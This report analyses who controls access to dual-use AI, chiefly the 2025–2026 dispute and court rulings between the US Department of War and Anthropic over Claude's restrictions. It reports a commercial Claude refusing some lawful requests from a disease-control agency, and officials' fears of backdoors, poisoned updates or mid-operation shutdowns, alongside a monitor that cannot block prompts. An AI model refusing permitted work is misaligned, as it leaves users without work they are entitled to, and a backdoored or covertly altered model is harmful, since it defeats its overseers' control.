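# Who controls access to a powerful AI or communication channel when scientists and the military disagree

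## What it means to control access to a dual-use system

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Examples include nuclear reactors, encryption, satellite navigation and now the most capable AI models. Researchers and armed forces often want the same system for different purposes, and often disagree about who else should have it. Controlling access to such a system means deciding who may use it, for what, and on whose terms.

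Late in 2025, the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since that September) and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over limits on the department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform under a contract that allowed it to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions by citing the model's behaviour and failures. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it.

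The department and the company had different kinds of control over Claude. The department could run the model without the company watching, while the company had written the terms of use, and neither could do the other's part.

### Five decisions under one name

Access means having both permission and the practical ability to use a system, whether or not one possesses it. Permission is of little use without that ability. In a talk titled *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, the speaker asked how many people in the room had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one. A model that anyone may download is available to everyone but accessible mainly to people with the hardware and skill to run it.

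Custody is physical or technical possession of something such as a warhead, a satellite, or a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Unlike a warhead, weights are a file that can be copied, so a developer can give another party full custody and still keep it.

Admitting users is a separate matter, since the people who decide on admission need not hold anything. Nor do all applicants want the same thing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, distinguishes governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and security researchers who use it to repair their own systems. It then asks who sorts applicants into tiers, on what published criteria, and what somebody on the wrong side of the line can do about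 it. (Managed access is the name for grading permissions by identity, purpose and safeguards.)

A use restriction forbids people who already have access to a system from using it in certain ways. It can be set by a contract, a law or the system's own design. The Claude dispute was about use restrictions. Anthropic had never refused the department as a customer, and its military terms already permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

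Controlling access includes deciding who may know what the system can do, which people tend to forget. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to preview models whose capabilities pass a classified threshold. RUSI objects less to the preview than to the secrecy of the threshold, and contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators powers of inspection on a published legal basis. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because people who cannot find out what the threshold is are badly placed to argue that it is wrong.

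The last form of control is the power to switch the system off, which may belong to someone not yet listed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, says the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its customers by nationality in real time. Legal authority over the company was enough for the government to bring this about without having custody of any part of the system.

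### What law, contract and design can enforce

Law binds people who never signed an agreement, and it can require actions as well as forbid them. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gives the example of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government compel telecom providers to help it target foreigners abroad. Law can also restrict knowledge through classification, which makes disclosure an offence. But law works only on people whom a state can find and punish, so it can do little about a copy on a computer in another jurisdiction.

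The law also lags behind technology. Rostoum asks her readers to imagine a linguist at the National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, who is fluent in all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a person would be so rare that the agency would save her for important targets. A model that handles every dialect removes that scarcity, and with it a limit on surveillance that legislatures never had to write down. This is roughly Anthropic's reason for wanting a restriction tighter than the law. "All lawful uses" is only as strict as the existing statutes, which were written with other technology in mind.

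Contracts can fill such gaps, but they bind only the parties and usually help only after someone has noticed a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Department of War used the model. A limit that cannot be enforced immediately may still make a customer's lawyers hesitate. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals decision, gave weight to a disagreement about whether the terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way. The disagreement had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

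Buyers also have some control through procurement. A government can decline to buy a system, and a 2018 US statute lets agencies bar a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts if they find that its product poses a supply-chain risk to national security. Losing government business can hurt a company with many government customers more than a lawsuit would.

Technical design restricts a system at the moment of use, without a judge having to enforce the restriction. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data, or leave the model unchanged and vet its users. Modification and reproduction controls stop skilled users from getting around use controls by retraining the model or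 building a similar one.

Design is a coarse way to control access. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Officials who call built-in safeguards blunt instruments can cite cases like this. Design also carries a legal risk. The appeals court held that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" the product under the 2018 statute whatever the supplier's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reading, a developer that builds restrictions into its model gives the buyer a reason to use its procurement powers against the developer.

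### Why the weights matter so much

Shevlane compares access through a developer's servers to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user sends a request to machines that the developer runs and gets back an answer. The developer can record or refuse requests, close the user's account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* recounts how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided access to its earlier model GPT-3 in this way. Researchers could study the model while OpenAI kept possession of it, and companies needed OpenAI's approval to build products on it.

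A developer loses all of that control when it hands over the weights. The recipient copies the file to its own machines, so the developer can no longer log requests or close an account. The recipient can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and can pass the file on, and the developer cannot take it back. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, lists the loss of monitoring and of the power to intervene or revoke access among developers' reasons for keeping components closed.

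A developer might try to release a system without its dangerous part. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot. Shevlane argues that no amount of disclosure of this kind of know-how allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

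For the developer, putting a model on a military network is rather like releasing it openly, even though the public cannot download it. In the Claude litigation, it was undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it provided the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company could not alter the model, shut it down or read what users typed, and the deployed model did not change on its own. The company could still influence the system only through its earlier training of the model and through the next version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The D.C. Circuit evidently thought the timing mattered, because it told the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,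 the majority thought that training the model and supplying later updates gave the company enough influence.

Server access preserves the developer's control by making the user dependent on the developer and letting the developer see how the system is used, and a defence ministry objects to both. The developer need not be the one who decides who gets access, however. Shevlane notes that other bodies could make those decisions, or governments could regulate them, while the servers stay where they are.

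### One model, a laboratory and a command

Suppose a company has trained a model called Plover that is unusually good at finding faults in the software that runs power stations and waterworks. A university laboratory wants to use it to find these faults, warn the operators and publish the findings. A military command wants to use it to protect its own bases and, in a war, to shut down an enemy's grid.

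The command will not submit questions about an enemy's grid through a company's website, so it asks for the model's weights to run on its own closed network. The laboratory would also like the weights, since its research includes looking inside the model, but it could manage with less. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* discusses giving outside researchers "minimally sufficient access", the least that their work requires, through the developer's interface. Suppose the company gives the command custody of the weights and gives the laboratory a login.

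Someone has to decide which individuals can use the system. The company approves a professor but probably lets her university decide which of her doctoral students get access, until an export order excludes the two who hold foreign passports. At a military command, a security office issues the accounts, and the company never sees the list of users.

The company's terms forbid attacks on civilian infrastructure. It can program its own service to refuse to write working attack code, but this will frustrate the laboratory, because a working attack is the most convincing proof that a fault is real. The command will have its own copy of the weights, so there the company can rely only on a written promise to follow the terms. The company could train the model to refuse before delivering it, but the model might then refuse in the middle of an operation, which would give the command strong reason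 to retrain Plover or buy from another supplier.

Then the laboratory discovers that Plover can disable a common type of pump controller without human help. The laboratory wants to publish the finding so that waterworks can repair the fault. The command wants to keep it secret because the enemy uses the same pumps. The arrangements about custody, admission and use don't settle this disagreement. Whether a government may silence a university that found the fault by itself is an awkward legal question.

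If the company comes to regret providing access, it can close the laboratory's account within minutes, but it can't close the command's. The most it can do is decline to deliver the next Plover. The company therefore has more control over the laboratory than over the command, even though the command has more weapons. But the command also answers to ministers, military law and the courts, and much of the disagreement is about how far that accountability should count.

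### The parties

Disputes over access to a dual-use system involve more groups than the labels "scientists" and "the military" suggest. Academic researchers mostly want to examine the system, reproduce results and publish them. Company scientists know the system best, but management owns it or acts for its owners, and signs the contracts. Military officers operate the system and face the consequences when it fails, while civilian ministers set policy and often negotiate. In the Claude dispute, the department's positions came from two civilian officials, Hegseth and an under secretary, Emil Michael. Legislatures write the statutes that ministers invoke, and courts decide whether ministers stayed within those statutes, not whether a use of AI is wise.

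Neither scientists nor officers are united, and the briefs that outsiders filed with the D.C. Circuit are better evidence of this than any survey at hand. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries supported Anthropic against the department that many of them had served. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported it, "in their personal capacities", although OpenAI's management had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The filings show that a company's position is not the same as its scientists', but they reveal little about how many colleagues agreed, because the signers volunteered and retired officers may not represent serving ones.

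### Civilian control, and what it leaves open

Democracies hold to the principle of civilian control of the military, under which soldiers take orders from civilians who answer to voters. Its purpose is to keep the military from governing. In the United States, the elected President is commander-in-chief, a civilian secretary runs the defense department, and Congress raises the forces, pays for them and makes rules for them.

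Both sides of the Claude dispute appealed to something close to civilian control of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei had already written that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". They kept disagreeing despite sharing this principle, which suggests that it does not settle their dispute. The principle ranks ministers above generals, but a supplier is outside the chain of command, so the principle does not determine what a private firm must sell to the military.

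Fried argues that defining a weapon, or meaningful human involvement in a decision to fire, is a legal and political judgment that democracies leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If each company writes its own definitions into its terms, an operation may comply with one supplier's policy and breach another's. She also argues that a firm that can suspend service in a crisis has a "de facto veto" over the state. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, emphasizes the practical uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

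The worry about reliability is serious, but a company that refuses to sell on the buyer's terms does not have a "veto" if the buyer can buy from another. Hegseth himself said that the department had many other vendors. Fried's argument would be much stronger if only one company could supply the capability, or if the forces had already built their operations around its model.

The principle of civilian control also doesn't specify which civilians should have control. A President, a legislature and a court are all civilian authorities, and they can disagree. The principle doesn't address whether the university laboratory should have Plover.

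What remains to be found in any particular dispute is the final say: the power to settle a disagreement over access or use when the parties cannot. It may sit with a different body for each of the five decisions, and sometimes nobody has it until a crisis forces the matter. The way to find it is to put the same questions to every case:

- Who holds the system?
- Who admits users to it?
- Who limits what they may do with it, and by law, by contract or by design?
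- Who may know what it can do, and who can switch it off?
- To whom can the losing side appeal?
- How did the disagreement end, and did the people who had the final say on paper turn out to have it in practice?

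## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025–2026

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, more than a year before anybody in the Pentagon called its maker, Anthropic, a security risk. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security customers, supplied through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, reports that four American AI companies got contracts of that size that month.

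Anthropic's terms for military work already forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans before the Pentagon demanded that it drop the two bans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed the government's records and found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

### The demand, and the reasons for refusing it

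The demand came in autumn 2025, with the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal platform. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made it general policy in a memorandum telling officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. The memorandum included a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that the negotiators can't have had much room to make an exception for one company, since every other supplier could have asked for the same.

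Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been trading emails and draft clauses since December. Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exclusions. Lethal autonomous warfare means, roughly, letting a machine choose and attack its targets without a person deciding each time. Anthropic thought Claude could not do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In a public statement that Harris and Cho quote, the company said that using current models this way would endanger "America's warfighters and civilians". This objection is to the models' reliability, so a more reliable model would answer it.

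Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly a warning about its product and partly a moral refusal. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended, and he thought existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. But the company also called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights", an objection that would apply even to a model that never made errors, and said that removing Claude's restrictions would contradict the company's "deeply held values". Anthropic's defenders tend to talk about the product warning, while its critics tend to talk about the moral refusal.

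### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

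These two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the armed forces to keep and the second that it was too important for them to lose. People in a negotiation often make whatever threats they can, so the inconsistency doesn't prove that Hegseth saw no danger, but it did make the danger harder to believe in later.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered in private to help the department move to another supplier.

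President Trump announced his decision online at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts office. Anthropic had to continue serving the department for up to six months.

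On Monday, 2 March, after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the department had relied on two separate statutes and had applied the designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A company excluded under the newer statute has 60 days from the notice to petition the federal appeals court in Washington directly, according to Lawfare, a site on national-security law. The older statute has no such route, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the two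 social media posts, in the district court in San Francisco.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A better version of the accusation starts from the limits that statutes, treaties and military regulations already place on commanders. The people who write and apply those limits answer to voters. If a supplier adds its own limits, part of the decision about how to fight moves to people whom voters didn't elect and can't vote out. The supplier's limits are also imprecise. It is unclear how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", or how little human attention makes a weapon autonomous, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to negotiate either question. The officer needs a tool that will do any lawful task it is able to do, and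 needs to know beforehand that it will.

Michael had some evidence that the worry was more than theoretical. He declared that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The second complaint is weak because the records do not show what the executive's concern was, no one at Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

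The department's best argument concerns the telephone call. Under a flat ban, an officer knows in advance to use something other than Claude, but if the company can lift the ban by telephone, someone there takes part in the decision during the operation, which is fairly close to what people mean by a veto. Anthropic presumably offered the exception as a concession, and Judge Lin read it that way. Unfortunately for the company, it made a restriction that could have worked as a fixed rule look like a role in military decisions.

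Anthropic's side starts from the ordinary commercial idea that a manufacturer may decline to sell its product for uses in which it knows the product fails. An engine maker that refuses to certify an engine for a certain helicopter does not gain control of the air force, even if the air force badly wants the helicopter. The developer of a language model knows things about it that the customer doesn't, and Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A use can be lawful even if the model can't do it. If the department disagreed about the risk, it could buy from another company, as both sides had said.

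The strength of the "buy from somebody else" argument depends on how hard it is to switch providers. Trump and Hegseth both demanded six months of continued service, which suggests that switching was not easy. But MeriTalk reports that by June Michael put the department's move to other providers at about two-thirds complete, with minimal disruption. The department therefore did depend on Claude, but for months rather than years. During those months, Anthropic's leverage came from its control over the next version.

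The argument from exit has another weakness, which Anthropic's supporters mention less. It works only while some competent rival accepts the terms that Anthropic refuses. Hegseth said that no other vendor had raised these concerns. If every frontier developer adopted the same two exclusions, the armed forces would have no alternative supplier, and the developers would together be setting policy, even if unintentionally. Many people would welcome that policy but might be less pleased with the next one the developers set.

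Everything in the department's case supports a decision to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic never disputed that the department could do this. The lawsuits were about whether the department could go further.

### Two statutes, one label

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Both laws let an agency exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk" and require the same two findings, but their definitions and procedures differ.

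| Element | 10 U.S.C. §3252 | 41 U.S.C. §4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that agencies buy, whether or not for such systems |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
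| Findings the official must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| The supplier's chance to reply | No advance notice in the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency may put off when national security is urgently at stake |
| Congress | The official must notify committees | The official must notify committees |
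| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

The third and fourth rows matter most. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, but "any person" plainly includes an American company with an honest motive, and one can "manipulate" a product openly. A defender of Anthropic can reply that "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and that lawyers usually interpret the last word in such a list in light of the others. Much of the disagreement among the judges in Washington is about which reading is correct.

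The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* also argued for a narrow reading of the 2018 law. The foundation wrote that Congress had defined the risk in technical and operational terms, and that the wider act puts mitigation and engagement with industry ahead of outright bans.

Section 3252 also contains a clause that can prevent any court review when the department limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare published an argument that Anthropic had several ways around this clause. The government ultimately put its whole administrative record on the public docket, and Judge Lin then ruled.

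### Why Judge Lin struck down one designation

Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. Her decision rests heavily on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. Michael had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that Claude might contain backdoors. The government's record included no description of how any of this could happen. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a delivered model is static and that the company cannot access it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

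The government stopped defending the backdoor theory as the case went on. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that the department tests each new version first and decides when to install it.

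She was equally unimpressed by the evidence that Claude refuses work. The refusals in the record came from the commercial model used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found no indication that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with Anthropic's remedy. Anthropic's head of public sector testified that government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

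Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, who are not neutral. It settled the matter in court because the government offered nothing to contradict them, even though it runs the model on its own networks and had begun to audit it for malicious intrusions. It is reasonable to treat the evidence about access as strong, because the department could easily have disproved false claims about it. The evidence that testing would reveal hidden changes in training is weaker, because nobody knows how to test a language model exhaustively.

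Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and that Anthropic had acted openly. A supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The procedure was also defective. The Secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate, but Hegseth's letters to the committees contained only the conclusion. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while also negotiating with Anthropic.

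The department argued that declining to renew a contract was not enough, because Claude also reaches it inside other companies' products and ordinary purchasing decisions might not catch a subcontractor that uses it. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary debarment rules already cover subcontracts above $45,000. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf goods, however, and a plain commercial subscription to Claude would arguably qualify. The department's argument might have been more persuasive if it had been made in March.

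Lin's constitutional holdings went beyond the statute. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way anyway. Michael had made the first part easy to show by writing that the risk increased as Anthropic dealt with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in force for two years without raising alarm and Hegseth did not threaten a designation until the dispute was public.

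That inference is weaker than it looks, because for most of those two years the department had not asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions. A firm refusal was therefore also new, and it came at about the same time as the publicity. Lin had other grounds for separating the two, though. The government maintained that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which implies that signing would not have removed the risk. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to explain as a message to a suspected saboteur. The government was also discussing collaboration with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, while it defended the designation.

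Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the designation, since a short reply could have cleared up the misunderstanding about backdoors. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That decision required the government to hear from a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless the government could show particular urgency.

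Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She ruled that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude on his orders. But she sided with five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the records did not show that they had made final decisions.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

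The D.C. Circuit signalled its view early, on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The same three judges heard the argument on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer told them that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

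Outside groups filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the main round of filings in April. The filers were as different as the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic moral theologians, 149 former judges (with the Democracy Defenders Fund) and the main technology trade associations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the department, which won.

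After Lin's decision, the government told the appeals court that the ruling had no bearing on the case there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions". MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) summarizes the filing. On 25 September, the appeals court denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In the key sentence, quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority said the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considers necessary and the contract permits. Such manipulation takes place in training, so Anthropic's lack of access after delivery hardly helps its case, and neither does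 its honesty. Like its competitors, Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests and says so publicly. Once the statute covers that practice, Anthropic would not deny most of the facts the department needs.

Lin saw the refusals at the disease-control agency as a fault that the company had fixed. But they also show that a model's training can stop a government employee from doing lawful work even when nobody at the company meant any harm. A general who wants to know whether the tool will answer has reason to worry about that, whatever the supplier's intentions. The episode can't show how often Claude Gov, which Anthropic tailored to government users, would refuse a military user.

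Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law gives no power to blacklist a contractor for enforcing its own restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way. The quotation comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently an Argentine website's copy of an ABC News report. In one online summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argues that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition. The summary probably omits a "not", since that position would make her dissent hard to explain.

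Henderson seems right about where the majority's reading leads. If training a model to refuse some requests counts as potential manipulation, then every frontier developer is a potential supply-chain risk, and the department excludes or keeps each one according to how far the Secretary trusts it. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority answered that balancing the risks of a new technology is the Secretary's responsibility and that he had stayed within the law. A court that takes this view will seldom overrule a Secretary who can point to a real disagreement with a supplier.

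The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings, but not all of it. The First and Fifth Amendments apply the same way under either procurement law, yet Lin found violations of both and the D.C. Circuit rejected claims under both.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed the President's order and a boycott of Anthropic that reached far beyond military purchasing, and she treated these as the government punishing a citizen. The appeals court reviewed a single decision about what the department would allow in its own supply chain, which looks more like a customer choosing what to buy. Yet Lin also held that Anthropic would win under the more lenient test that courts apply when the government acts as a customer. On due process, the courts probably divided over urgency. The 2018 law allows an agency to act first and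 hear the supplier afterwards if the matter is urgent, and the majority accepted that it was. That was generous to the department, which wanted to keep the supposedly dangerous product for another six months, although no one can remove a system from military networks overnight.

The remaining disagreement is over how far judges should look behind a Secretary's stated reasons. Lin compared those reasons with the posts, dates and emails, and concluded that the reasons were a pretext. The majority in Washington mainly asked whether a reasonable official could have had the fear that Hegseth's department described.

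### What the Pentagon may do now

Neither court required the department to use Claude. Under Lin's ruling, the department may choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by any lawful means, but it may not enforce the section 3252 designation or the order that its contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that the order had no statutory basis. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department may continue removing Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using Claude in work for the department.

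The combined effect is that a defence contractor's engineers can't use Claude on a Pentagon project, but its accounts office can still use it. Civilian agencies can use it too, and the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, put Anthropic back on its lists after the injunction in March.

The money at stake is hard to judge. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate can't be checked against events because Lin's injunction took effect within a month. Harris and Cho note that the $200 million contract was small compared with the company's annualized revenue, which rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May.

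On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and he may have selected them because they were reversals. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction had meanwhile been on hold in San Francisco, at both sides' request, to await the ruling from Washington. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to choose between them.

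Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed the effect of its decision. The delay does little for Anthropic, since the court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. The department kept replacing Claude during the litigation, and MeriTalk reported that the department's offices and contractors had to remove all Anthropic software from their networks by 29 September. If Anthropic wins before the full court, it will regain the right to compete for the department's business, but it will face the suppliers that have replaced it.

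## Military contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the objections of staff

Google's employees started a dispute over military AI eight years before Anthropic had its own. It concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 whose software identifies objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Google supplied machine-learning tools for picking out objects in drone footage, and said that the tools only flagged images for a person to review. In 2018 roughly four thousand employees signed a petition against the work, according to NeuronFeed's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon amid employee opposition*. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war.

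Google gave its staff part of what they asked for. It let the contract expire and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It also said it would keep working with armed forces on other things. In February 2025 Google deleted the list, ending the ban on weapons after less than seven years. It needed nobody's agreement to do this, because a company's principles aren't a contract with its staff.

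### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, set out three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every other lab. It also claimed its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

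Many customers disapproved. Harris and Cho mention reports of people uninstalling ChatGPT, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday, 2 March, OpenAI announced additional contract language on surveillance. The company said this was for clarity, though the weekend's publicity probably influenced the decision.

Google's agreement followed at the end of April. The Information, a technology news site, reported it first, and a source confirmed to Axios that it allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so the public knows its wording only through an anonymous source.

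On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The only term it gives is "lawful operational use". Some of these companies had not finished their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department announced neither prices nor dates. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the department had already deployed OpenAI and SpaceX on these networks before the announcement.

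Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". He wanted "diversity of supply", including open-source models. A department that runs several companies' models can lose one without much trouble, and if it holds an open model's weights, no supplier can withdraw that model.

### What the wording forbids

OpenAI is the only one of the eight to have published clauses of any length. Its clause on weapons bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't require human control where no existing rule does.

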